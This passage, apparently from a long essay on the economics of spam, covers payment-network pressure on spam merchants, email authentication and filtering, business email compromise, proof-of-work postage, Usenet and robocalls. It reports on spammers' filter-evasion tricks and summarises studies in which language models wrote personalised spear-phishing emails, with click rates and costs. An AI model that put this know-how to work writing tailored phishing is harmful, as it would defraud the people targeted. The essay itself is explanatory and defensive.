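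One sale could involve six countries. For example, a botnet sent an email that advertised Viagra and linked to a web address registered in Russia. A server in China directed the visitor to a site hosted in Brazil. The payment page ran on a machine in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan received the money, and the parcel arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later.

Most of these parts were cheap to replace. A web address could cost less than $1 in bulk, and control of a thousand hacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10. Banks were harder to replace, because getting a new account took days or weeks and few banks would knowingly accept this kind of business. Three banks handled the payments for over 95 percent of the goods in the study, weighted by how much spam advertised them.

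The 95 percent figure covers only drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Levchenko and colleagues didn't buy from every site, so they assumed that all the shops in an affiliate program used the same bank, which was true of nearly all their purchases. Over another four months of ordering, many programs changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

One proposal was for American banks to refuse card payments to the banks that served spammers. Brand owners and card networks soon tried a more targeted approach. A brand owner would order its own product from a suspicious site and use the payment record to identify the site's bank. It then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank if it kept the merchant as a customer.

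In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results. They completed 429 orders from 40 affiliate programs over two years and obtained data on about 170 complaints. All but a handful of the accounts that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the researchers next ordered from a program after one of its accounts went out of use.

| Outcome | No known complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, drugs (32 accounts) | Complaint, software (16 accounts) |
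|---|---|---|---|
| Order went through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Order went through a different bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints clearly caused merchants to lose their bank accounts. But drug sellers usually found another bank, and they were no more likely to stop taking orders than sellers whose accounts had closed without a known complaint. Software sellers stopped more often, though the sample was only 16 accounts.

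The sellers' own messages are better evidence that the software campaign worked. In November 2011 a program called OEMPay told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. Soon afterward, someone wrote on a Russian-language trade forum that all the software programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of one large software company, which had complained about every program and kept complaining about each new account. A bank that took on one of these merchants could therefore expect trouble almost immediately. The complaints about drugs were less thorough, and the drug business was larger and more profitable.

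Moving to a new bank was also expensive. Banks commonly held back 10 percent of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, in case customers demanded refunds. A merchant that lost its account could lose this money, in many cases more than $1 million, and it lost sales while it looked for a new bank.

### How the merchants responded

Each complaint began with a test order, so merchants tried to identify the investigators among their customers. Fourteen drug programs telephoned buyers to confirm their orders. Others asked for a copy of a driver's license, a credit card or a prescription. Real customers often gave up when they saw these requests. After one program began asking new customers for photo identification, an advertiser complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were going through.

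Gans once proposed to Yahoo and Google that they use false responses against spammers, for instance by filling in the forms in fraudulent emails until the sender couldn't find the real victims. He learned that American law would treat this as an attack. Rao and Reiley also suggested "spamming the spammers" to raise their costs. The test orders had some of the same effect with far fewer false customers, because any order might lead to the loss of a bank account.

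Other merchants tried to avoid complaints. Two programs that sold pirated software kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products while still selling pirated copies of other companies' software. Some pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions. This weakened the trademark case against them, but fewer customers would recognize the generic name sildenafil citrate than Viagra.

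Many merchants also disguised their payments. Card networks require a code for the merchant's type of business, and in 2010 close to 90 percent of the drug payments had the right one. After Visa tightened its rules on pharmacies in 2011, merchants began posing as grocers or cosmetics shops. By the last two months of the study, about 70 percent of drug payments had the wrong code. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Banks closed such accounts quickly when they found out, without needing proof of a trademark violation.

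Several sellers tried other forms of payment, including Western Union, PayPal and Bitcoin. By all accounts, the software sellers' attempts failed, probably because customers were used to paying by card. Card payments had made up over 95 percent of one large online pharmacy's revenue.

Spam declined in these years from peaks of 6 trillion messages a month to just under 1 trillion, according to Symantec data that Krebs on Security charted in January 2013. The Rustock seizure, the payment campaign and better filters overlapped, so these totals can't show how much each contributed.

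The payment campaign worked only on spammers who needed a card network. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* studies a later type of spam, in which the sender threatens to publish sexual material about the recipient unless they pay in Bitcoin. This sender needs no shop or merchant account. Someone who spams a forum for a political sponsor doesn't need money from its readers either.

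## How email filters and sender reputation work

Filters put each message through a series of checks. A pharmacy ad sent from an infected home computer would go through them in roughly the order below, though providers arrange the checks differently and keep many details secret.

### The connection

To deliver a message, the sending computer connects to the recipient's mail server. The connection reveals the sending computer's numerical internet address before any of the message arrives. The server looks up that address in a blocklist of recent spam sources and can refuse the connection if it finds a match. This check uses the fewest resources of any, because the lookup takes a fraction of a second.

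Spammers began using dial-up connections in 1997 because they got a new IP address each time they reconnected, according to *Analysis of Bulk Email Campaigns using a Challenge-Response Anti-Spam System* (Isacenkova, 2013). Mail servers started refusing mail from dial-up addresses, which led to shared blocklists.

Many blocklists get their data from *spam traps*, email addresses that no real person uses. A blocklist's operator might hide one in a web page's code, where only a program that collects addresses would find it. Nobody has signed up for anything with that address, so whoever writes to it is almost certainly sending spam.

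Kanich and colleagues compared one such list with Storm's activity for about two weeks in 2008. The list held 4 to 6 million addresses at any time. Of the 40,864 infected computers that reported on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on it. About three-quarters of these were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive instructions to send spam, and had typically been listed for more than four days. The rest were typically listed an hour and a half after receiving their instructions. Most of the computers that were never listed had failed to deliver any messages.

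The amount of mail the blocklists stopped is harder to estimate. Servers turned away about three-quarters of Storm's messages, but some of those went to addresses that didn't exist. Kanich and colleagues also compared delivery before and after a computer was blocklisted, at 10,879 email domains (the part of an address after the @ sign). At some domains, delivery fell to almost nothing after the listing, although other defenses may have started blocking the computer at about the same time. Other domains had refused nearly everything from the start. Many less frequently targeted domains seemed to have no effective defense and accepted spam from both listed and unlisted computers.

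Blocklists also left spammers needing a constant supply of addresses with no history, and Kanich and colleagues think this is why spammers built large botnets.

### Who sent the message

Email's original design lets anyone put any address in the "From" line, much as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. Three standards now make this forgery harder: SPF (Sender Policy Framework), DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), and DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), which builds on the other two.

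| Standard | How it works | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail | An approved server sent the message, for the domain in a return address that readers rarely see |
| DKIM | The sender adds a digital signature, and the receiving server checks it against a key that the domain publishes | The signing domain takes responsibility for the message, and nobody has altered the signed parts |
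| DMARC | The receiving server checks whether a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line | The domain that readers see in the "From" line authorized the message |

DMARC closes a gap in SPF and DKIM. A spammer could register a domain, pass both checks for it, and still put a bank's address in the "From" line. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains that a message passes DMARC only if it passes SPF or DKIM for the domain in the "From" line.

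DMARC also lets a domain's owner ask other mail servers to reject messages that fail, treat them as suspicious, or take no action. The current version is Herr and Levine's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (2026). According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), that version put DMARC on the formal standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards, after years of work.

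A message can pass all of these checks even if nobody wants it. A scammer can register a domain that resembles an insurance company's and set up all three standards correctly. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* describes attackers who targeted hospitals in a similar way, using domains that added "-insurance" or "-med" to the names of real organizations.

Spammers can also get a trusted company to send the message for them. Kaspersky found scammers who put their pitch in the description of a Google Forms survey, then filled in the survey using the victim's email address, so that Google emailed the victim a notification containing the pitch. Others registered an organization with OpenAI, entered a scam link or phone number as its name, and added their victims as members, so that OpenAI emailed them invitations. Some posted ads in old, unmoderated forums because the forum software would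 email each new comment to everyone following the thread. These messages can pass authentication because the companies named in them sent them.

Authentication connects a message to the right sender's history. Without it, a sender's good record would be of little use to filters, because any spammer could pose as that sender.

### What the sender has done before

A *sender reputation* is a record of a sender's past behavior that an email provider uses to decide how to treat the sender's next message. Providers don't publish their formulas, but Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes several of the factors.

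One factor in a sender's reputation is how often people report its messages as spam. Google calculates this rate daily and tells bulk senders to keep it below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent. For a company that sends 5,000 messages a day, those limits are five and 15 reports. The penalty increases gradually, so rates above 0.1 percent already make messages less likely to reach the inbox, and rates of 0.3 percent or more do greater damage. A sender above 0.3 percent also can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row.

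Google also looks at how much mail a sender has sent before, and advises senders to increase their volume slowly. A domain that jumps from 50 messages one day to 500,000 the next may well belong to a spammer, or to a business whose account a spammer has taken over. Splitting the mail among subdomains doesn't help, because Google adds their totals together. Anyone who reaches about 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts in one day permanently counts as a bulk sender.

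Email providers are less lenient with new domains. When Google introduced its current rules, it applied them gradually to established bulk senders and on a faster schedule to domains that had not sent at that volume before. As the last section explained, a domain could cost a spammer less than $1. If a new domain were as trusted as one with years of good behavior, a spammer with a bad record could just switch to a new one. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick made this argument about online identities in general in a 2001 paper, *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, which argues that when identities are easy to replace, even honest newcomers have to earn trust.

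### What the message contains

The first effective content filters looked for copies. Isacenkova dates the idea to 1999, when a researcher noticed that most spam messages were nearly identical. A server could reduce a reported message to a short code, called a *fingerprint*, and share it so that other servers would recognize the message. This worked well until about 2002, when spammers got software that randomized the text. The Storm botnet later made every message different by filling the blanks in templates from lists of words.

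Statistical filters don't need exact copies. The programmer Paul Graham popularized them in a 2002 essay called *A Plan for Spam*. They use Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write in terms of odds:

odds of spam after reading = odds before reading × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × …

Each *L* is how many times more likely a particular word is to appear in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter learns these numbers from messages people have already sorted.

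Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam are 1 to 1 before the filter reads it. The message contains one word that is 20 times as likely to appear in spam as in legitimate mail, and another that is twice as likely. The odds become 1 × 20 × 2, or 40 to 1, which is a probability of 40/41, or about 98 percent.

Multiplying the numbers treats words as if they appeared independently, but a message that mentions "Viagra" is much more likely to mention "pills" as well. The filter therefore counts some of the same evidence twice, and its probability estimates end up too extreme. It can still sort mail well, because it only has to put each message on the right side of a cutoff.

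The cutoff depends on how bad a *false positive* is. If losing a real message is 100 times as bad as seeing a spam message, the filter should block only when the odds of spam are above 100 to 1, and this message should reach the inbox.

A filter can use the sender's reputation to set the odds that a message is spam before reading it. If 99 of the last 100 messages from a domain were legitimate, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same two words raise them only to 40 to 99, or about a 29 percent chance of spam. If nine of the last ten messages were spam, the odds start at 9 to 1 and rise to 360 to 1, which is above the cutoff. A real pharmacy can therefore write about its products in words that would get a stranger's message blocked. Modern filters combine the evidence in more complicated ways, but the principle is similar.

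Spammers responded by adding words common in real mail, sometimes whole passages from novels or news stories. If the example message also contained five words that are each a third as common in spam as in real mail, the odds that it was spam would fall from 40:1 to 40:243, a probability of about 14 percent.

Graham's filter was fairly resistant to this because it used only the 15 most telling words in each message. Most words from a novel are about equally common in spam and real mail, so they weren't among the 15. The filter also learned from each user's own messages. For an architect, the strongest signs of real mail might be her clients' names, which a spammer writing to a million people can't know. Spammers also tried misspellings such as "V1agra". These worked until the filter had processed a few examples. After that, the misspelling was stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling,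 because almost nobody else writes the word that way.

Spammers then put their text in images to get past filters that read only words. Filters began to extract text from images, take fingerprints of the images, and treat messages with a large picture and little text as suspicious. Spammers responded by adding speckled backgrounds and varying the picture slightly in each message. They still hide content in images. Kaspersky reports that in 2025 blackmailers put their cryptocurrency payment addresses in QR codes, and scammers impersonating personnel departments put QR codes inside attached PDFs.

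Filters can also check where a message leads, since an ad needs a link or a phone number. Kanich and colleagues recorded how quickly visitors came to their copy of Storm's pharmacy. Almost 30 percent of the visits by automated programs came within 20 seconds of the spam going out, which suggests that security companies were inspecting the links as soon as the messages arrived. Only about 10 percent of human visitors came right away, so defenders had time to identify a bad site before most people clicked. But Kaspersky found some spammers wrapping their links in services meant to protect people from dangerous sites, so that other security systems would classify the links as safe.

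After these checks, the provider rejects the message, puts it in the spam folder or delivers it to the inbox. In 2008 Hotmail refused most of Storm's messages outright, while Gmail accepted many and then filed them as junk. If a recipient reports a message that reached the inbox, the report becomes part of the sender's reputation and helps train the content filter.

### The rules for bulk senders

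These checks work better when honest senders identify themselves by authenticating their mail. For years many didn't, and attackers could hide among them. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced that from February 2024 Gmail would require bulk senders to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and keep their rate of spam reports below a fixed limit. Yahoo announced similar requirements at the same time.

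Google asks bulk senders to pass both SPF and DKIM and to publish a DMARC record. It began enforcing these rules more strictly in November 2025 and now rejects some messages that break them. Microsoft has similar rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer email services. According to its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, messages from these domains that fail the requirements have gone to the junk folder since May 5, 2025, and Microsoft may reject them if the sender doesn't fix the problem.

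The rules clearly increased authentication. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figures that Gmail users were sent 65 percent, or 265 billion, fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. If both numbers describe the same change, Gmail users were still sent about 143 billion such messages. Valimail sells authentication services. So does dmarcian, which reviewed the rules a year after the announcement and found that Yahoo had no data on their effect yet.

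Many senders did only the minimum. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) analyzed the public email settings of the million most popular domains. In July 2026, 458,467 of them had a DMARC record, but only 46.9 percent of those fully enforced it by asking other servers to reject or quarantine every message that failed. Most of the others asked for no action. More than 58,000 domains had the same minimal record, which Berezin thinks their owners copied to satisfy the new rules and then forgot about. The share that enforced DMARC had fallen slightly over the previous month.

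These figures all measure authentication, not how much less spam people received. A spammer who sets everything up correctly can comply with most of the rules. Only the limit on spam reports depends on whether people want the mail.

### How much spam is left

Spam's share of email has fallen by about half since its peak, based on Isacenkova's figures for 2002 to 2013 and Kaspersky's figure for 2025.

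| Year | Spam's share of email | Spam messages per 100 legitimate ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 9% | 10 |
| 2004 | 72% | 257 |
| 2010 | 89% | 809 |
| 2013 | 66% | 194 |
| 2025 | 45% | 82 |

The ratio of spam to legitimate mail was about a tenth as high in 2025 as in 2010. Different companies collected these figures from different customers, so small differences mean little. Filters don't account for the whole decline. Botnet shutdowns and the loss of card payments also hurt spammers, and legitimate companies now send many newsletters and automated notices. The decline hasn't been steady. Spam's share of email was 2.28 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2024, but it rose late in the year and reached 52.87 percent in November.

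Most of this spam never reaches an inbox. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, and in 2023 it said it was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If both figures are right, at most about 15 million a day got through. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reports that Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, so that would be at most about one message a day for every 170 users.

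These are Google's own claims, and a provider can't easily count the spam it misses. It can count user reports, but some people delete spam without reporting it and others believe it. A high block rate also doesn't show how many real messages the filter blocked by mistake.

Spammers and email filters now both use AI. Researchers at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks estimated that AI now writes more than half of spam, according to Columbia Engineering. Spammers mainly used it to correct typos and grammar, and their strategies hardly changed. The lead author warned that better writing makes spam harder to detect and possibly more convincing.

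AI could also write a completely different message for each recipient, which would make mass mailings harder to spot. But the added cost is harder to justify when hardly anyone buys. If each message cost a tenth of a cent to write, a million would cost $1,000, more than 12 times the $80 that spammers paid in 2008 to have a million messages sent.

Wen says Gmail introduced a large language model in 2024, trained on spam, phishing and malware, that blocks 20 percent more spam and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day as before. The 20 percent figure is hard to interpret, because a filter that already stops 99.9 percent of spam can't stop 20 percent more of the same mail. Wen also says users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. That measure is closer to what people experience, but more convincing scams might also draw fewer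 reports.

So far, AI has not brought back the conditions of 2010, perhaps partly because writing was never a large part of a spammer's costs. Spammers could use one text for millions of messages, and they already had software to vary it.

### Why the defenders won at bulk spam

Spammers found a way around every one of these checks, yet bulk spam became only a minor nuisance for most people. The defenders had some advantages that no single trick could remove.

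A few large providers see a great deal of the world's mail. Berezin found that in July 2026 Google's and Microsoft's business services received the mail of 38.6 percent of the popular domains that accept email. The next largest company Berezin could identify had 1.9 percent. Over the previous ten years, the share of domains running their own mail server fell from 44.6 to 22.4 percent. These figures exclude personal accounts, such as ordinary Gmail addresses, which add to the mail the same companies see.

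Large providers can filter spam better because they recognize campaigns earlier. Suppose a spammer sends a million messages to random people, one in 1,000 recipients reports the message, and a provider needs 20 reports to be sure it is spam. A provider with a fifth of all mailboxes will have 20 reports after 20,000 messages reach its users. By then the spammer has sent only 100,000 messages in total, so the provider can block the remaining 90 percent of the messages addressed to its users. A provider with one in every 10,000 mailboxes will receive only 100 messages from the whole campaign and probably no reports, so it has to rely on blocklists or buy a filter from a company that handles more mail.

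Storm's pharmacy campaign fits this pattern. Yahoo let about one message in 58,000 into the inbox, and Gmail let in about one in 15,000. The researchers' university department used a commercial filter with slightly looser settings than normal, which let through one in 760. The gap was smaller in another of Storm's campaigns, and Kanich and colleagues warn against ranking the services on so little data.

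User reports are another advantage. People constantly label mail by reporting spam and rescuing real messages from the spam folder, and they do it for free because they want a tidy inbox. When a new trick fools a filter, the filter therefore soon gets fresh examples to learn from. The labels also show whether people want a message, which authentication can't establish. Isacenkova cites an estimate that a third of users consider unsolicited marketing spam even when it comes from companies they know, while the other two-thirds want to receive it. Only recipients can make that judgment, and Google leaves it to them to decide whether a message is promotional.

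Spammers also have to send the same pitch many times to make a sale. At Storm's rate of one attempted purchase per 12.4 million messages, a spammer who stayed under 5,000 messages a day would wait almost seven years for a single customer. Getting one customer a day at that volume per domain would take about 2,500 domains, and each would need time to build a good record.

Filters can detect a campaign even when every message is worded differently, because the messages still share features such as senders, routes or links. Isacenkova took messages that filters had found hard to classify, grouped them into campaigns and judged each campaign as a whole, using only the technical information at the top of each message. Her method could classify half of the messages automatically, with a false positive rate of 0.2 percent. A fraudster who writes one careful email to one company's accountant gives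 a filter much less evidence, and needs only one reply.

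## What the defence of email cost and where it failed

A single fraudulent email from a hijacked account can get past all of an email provider's checks. Suppose a thief steals the email password of a supplier's bookkeeper, reads her correspondence and answers a customer's real question about an invoice, adding that the supplier has changed banks. Because the message comes from the supplier's usual mail server, it gets past blocklists, passes every authentication check and benefits from the supplier's good sender reputation. The text contains no link and resembles no earlier spam, and a filter can't detect that the account number, the only false detail, is wrong. The customer won't report the message because he believes it.

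This kind of fraud, in which a criminal hijacks or imitates a business's email account to get money, is called *business email compromise*. Phishing, the other category in the table, means tricking people into clicking a link or giving up a password. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest American figures.

| Crime | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
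|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | about $1,130 |

These totals include only what victims reported, and phishing often leads to thefts that the FBI counts under other headings. Even so, reported losses to business email compromise were about 15 times the $200 million a year that Rao and Reiley estimated for the whole spam industry. Losses were only about 3 percent higher than in 2023, so AI doesn't seem to have caused a surge. Victims linked 135 of the complaints to AI, though many wouldn't know if a thief had used it.

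Banks can sometimes stop a payment after the email filters have failed. In 2025 an FBI team asked them to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 cases, and they froze 58 percent of it. In March, a home buyer in Missouri got a fraudulent email with instructions to wire $1.3 million, and the team had the receiving account frozen. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognized the account from the earlier case and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the payment.

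### AI-written phishing

An attacker who has hijacked an account may not need to write well. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study of 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organizations. Most attackers who hijacked an employee's account sent generic messages, and many still took over more accounts. In the paper's own experiment on about 9,000 university employees, AI-written emails posing as internal mail worked about as well as those written by professional communicators.

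Two other studies tested whether AI can tailor phishing to individuals. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for each person and wrote an email based on what it found (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tried something similar on the staff of a German university (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). The table shows how many recipients clicked the link.

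| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues (101 people) | Czybik and colleagues (7,741 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, from existing spam or phishing | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Tailored by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI with human help | 56% | not tested |

The smaller study had about 25 people in each group, so its 12 percent is about three people. Its participants had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more willing to click. The German staff knew a phishing exercise was coming and had been told to delete anything suspicious.

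The human experts also tailored their emails to different degrees. In the smaller study, they wrote one email for their whole group, offering a research collaboration. In the German study, a senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 people and did more than twice as well as the AI. But that AI was a set of small models running on the researchers' own hardware, and stronger models might close the gap.

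Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring nearly tripled the click rate. That probably overstates the effect of tailoring, because only people with information about them online could get tailored emails, while most of those who got generic ones had none. Among people who had information online, about 7 percent clicked on the generic AI email, so tailoring raised the rate by about half. People with the most information online were the least likely to fall for tailored emails, at 6.3 percent.

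Each tailored email cost about 3 cents, or $30,000 per million, compared with $80 per million for hired spam in 2008. But one person in ten clicked, so a click cost only about 30 cents. Storm's pharmacy needed about 33,000 messages for each visit, which would cost $2.64 at the price of hired spam. The researchers had arranged for the university's filter to let their emails through, but this hardly mattered, because the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails they tested it on.

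### The price of a clean inbox

AI can also detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails in the test, its false positive rate could be as high as 15 percent.

At scale, even a very low rate of false positives blocks many real messages. The university that Bethany and colleagues studied delivered 30 million emails in 90 days. A stricter filter that blocked one real message in 1,000 would stop about 30,000 of them. The existing filters missed 934 phishing attacks in 60 days, or about 1,400 in 90. If the stricter filter caught all of those, it would still block more than 20 real messages for each additional attack it stopped.

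In 2015 Google said that less than 0.05 percent of wanted mail went to Gmail's spam folder. For someone who gets 45 wanted emails a day, that is up to eight misfiled emails a year. Most people would accept this unless one of them was important, such as a job offer.

False positives can also favour one side in a contest between persuaders. Hassan Iqbal and colleagues used new accounts to sign up for emails from candidates in the 2020 American elections. Gmail sent 68 percent of Republican candidates' emails to spam, compared with 8 percent of Democrats'. Outlook and Yahoo sent more of the Democrats' emails to spam than the Republicans', by smaller margins. A voter's choice of email provider therefore affected which side's messages reached the inbox. This doesn't show that anyone intended a bias, since the campaigns may have had different mailing habits.

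Filters also made it harder to run an independent mail server. A small server sends too little mail to build a strong reputation, and its internet address may be next to addresses that spammers have used. One spam report among 100 messages is a 1 percent rate, more than three times the limit Google sets for bulk senders. In 2022 the programmer Carlos Fenollosa announced that he was giving up hosting his own email after 23 years. He had followed the technical standards, but large providers kept rejecting his messages or sending them to spam folders.

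Many organizations now leave spam filtering to a large company. Rao and Reiley argue that economies of scale in fighting spam helped concentrate email among a few providers. *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery via DNS* (2020) found that about 24 percent of the domains it studied used Google or Microsoft to receive at least some of their mail. Berezin's 2026 figure was higher, but it came from a different sample.

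For most users this looks like a fair trade. They get an excellent filter, often for free, and can still write to anyone at any other provider. Fenollosa argues that an oligopoly has won and that a system once open to anyone with a server now has gatekeepers. A few companies decide whose mail arrives, keep many of their rules secret and rarely explain a rejection. Anyone can still send email through one of these companies, but people have mostly lost the ability to do without them. Recipients can't easily notice this loss, because they don't know about messages they never got.

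### Charging the sender

Some researchers hoped to avoid judging messages by making each one require some computing to send. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer solve a puzzle for each email. Honest people would barely notice a few seconds of computing, but a spammer with a million messages would need a great many computers.

Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently, shows how such a puzzle works. The sender combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and puts them through a function that produces a random-looking string of ones and zeros. The sender keeps changing the arbitrary number until the string starts with, say, 20 zeros. This takes about a million (2²⁰) attempts, while the recipient can check the answer with one. Each additional zero doubles the sender's work.

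Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. A computer cost about $1 a day to run, and a spammer might want another $1 in profit. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per email and could afford to again, so 2,000 emails a day would bring in the $2. Each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds (the 86,400 seconds in a day divided by 2,000) to limit a computer to that number.

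They then assumed that spammers hijack a million computers and pay nothing for them. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. To keep spam to 1 percent of that, each hijacked computer could send only 250 messages a day, so each message would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve.

The average computer not used for spam sent about 60 emails a day, excluding mailing lists. That is under both limits, but many people send mail in bursts. Using records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton estimated that the easier puzzle would inconvenience 5 percent of them and the harder one 13 percent.

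A million hijacked computers was a realistic assumption, since the Rustock botnet later had more than that. If every message had required solving the harder puzzle, a million computers could have sent only 250 million messages a day, less than 1 percent of what Rustock could send without puzzles. Puzzles might therefore have stopped most spam if honest senders could have tolerated them.

Other proposals tried to spare honest senders. Back suggested requiring proof of work only for the first message to a new contact. Laurie (2004) replied in *3. Proof-of-work analysis* that this might change the result but would add many complications. Gardner-Stephen proposed in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* that only senders of suspected spam should get puzzles. That would at least make false positives less harmful, because an honest sender would lose some computing time instead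 of the message.

Real postage would have hurt bulk spammers even more. At Storm's rate of one sale per 12.4 million messages, a charge of a hundredth of a cent per email would have added $1,240 to the cost of a sale worth about $98. But everyone else would have had to pay too, and Laurie and Clayton put the worldwide cost of 1 cent per email at $91 billion a year. Spammers using hijacked computers might also have left the owners to pay the charge.

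Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a refundable version called an *attention bond*. A stranger puts up a small sum, which the recipient can keep if the message wasn't worth reading. Suppose the bond is 5 cents. If recipients keep it from an honest sender one time in 50, the sender pays an average of 0.1 cents per message. If they keep it from a spammer half the time, the spammer pays 2.5 cents per message, or $25,000 per million. The system needs no definition of spam because recipients judge each message themselves. However, it requires a cheap way to move tiny payments between strangers, and recipients have a reason to keep the money even when they liked the message.

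None of these charges would have deterred the thief with the false invoice, because he sends few messages, can bill them to the bookkeeper's account, and stands to gain thousands of dollars.

### Usenet and the telephone

Usenet was a worldwide system of discussion groups that began around 1980. Each server passed copies of new posts to its neighbors, and nobody owned the whole network. In April 1994 two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their immigration services in more than 5,000 groups, and many others soon did the same.

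Volunteers responded with *cancel messages*, which told servers to delete a post. To avoid judging content, they agreed on a formula based only on repetition. For each copy of a post, they took the square root of the number of groups it appeared in, and added the results. Posts counted as spam if their total reached 20 within 45 days. So 20 copies posted separately to one group each qualified, while a single copy shared among nine groups scored 3.

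Usenet had no reliable way to check who had sent a cancel message, so cancel messages could also be used to silence honest users. Someone used them to delete posts by critics of Scientology, for example. Server operators also sometimes refused all posts from a provider that tolerated spammers. This could work, but it blocked the provider's honest customers too.

Usenet declined partly because of spam, but also because web forums were easier to use and file sharing made its servers expensive to run. It never had large providers like email's, which could pool millions of user reports and pay people to work on spam filters. When Google Groups stopped carrying new Usenet posts in 2024, Google said much of what remained was file sharing and spam.

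The telephone system has large, wealthy companies, but it still has a serious problem with robocalls, automated calls that usually play a recording. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives the latest monthly count, about 12 calls per person. Some are reminders people want, such as from a pharmacy or doctor. But according to Megaw's *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (2026), Americans received 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025 and lost $2 billion to them.

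Since June 2021, American regulators have required large phone companies to authenticate calls with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company signs each call and states how sure it is that the caller may use the number displayed. This makes it harder to fake a neighbor's number. But older parts of the network drop the signature, and a scammer who rents a real number can get a valid signature. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) reports that unwanted calls have declined in the five years since the crackdown. The decline in all robocalls looks modest, since the June 2026 figure is about 13 percent below YouMail's 2019 average of 4.9 billion a month.

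Phone companies also have less information than email providers, which can scan a message before deciding whether to deliver it. A phone company has to decide before the caller has said anything. Regulators have therefore concentrated on who can get onto the network. In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission voted to stop several Chinese telecom companies from getting American phone numbers directly, partly out of concern about espionage (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

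Most people now filter their own phone calls. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, eight in ten Americans said they generally don't answer their cellphone when an unknown number calls. Most of them check for a voicemail, but 14 percent of Americans ignore that too. This protects them from scammers, but it also shuts out honest strangers and makes it harder for pollsters to find out what the public thinks. The response rate to Pew's own telephone surveys fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2018, and Pew suspected that the growth in automated calls contributed to the latest drop.

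### Which abuse survived

Email's defenders did best against abuse that earned very little per message. Storm's pharmacy took in about $33 for every million messages that mail servers accepted. The scam calls and texts of 2025 took in about $68,000 per million, roughly 2,000 times as much. If a new defense stopped 99 percent of them and the rest worked as well as before, scammers would still take in about 20 times as much per million sent as Storm did per million accepted.

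Business email compromise can stay profitable at a much higher failure rate. A thief could send 1,000 tailored emails at 3 cents each, spending $30, and take $123,000 from the only one that succeeds. Filters can't make that unprofitable unless they catch nearly every message, which is hard because the messages look like ordinary business mail.

Defenders also did better against forged identities than against stolen ones. DMARC can stop a criminal from forging a bank's address, but not from sending email through a bank employee's hijacked account.

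## What persuasion in a forum costs and earns

An email reaches one person, but a forum comment can reach everyone who opens the thread. A planted comment therefore pays for itself when

*d* × *a* × *r* × *v* > *c*.

Here *c* is the cost of posting the comment, *d* is the chance that it gets past the platform's filters, *a* is the number of people who then read it, *r* is the share of them who change their minds, and *v* is what a changed mind is worth to the sponsor. Researchers have good data on the price of accounts and some on how often arguments change minds, but they mostly have to guess the number of readers.

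### Accounts and comments

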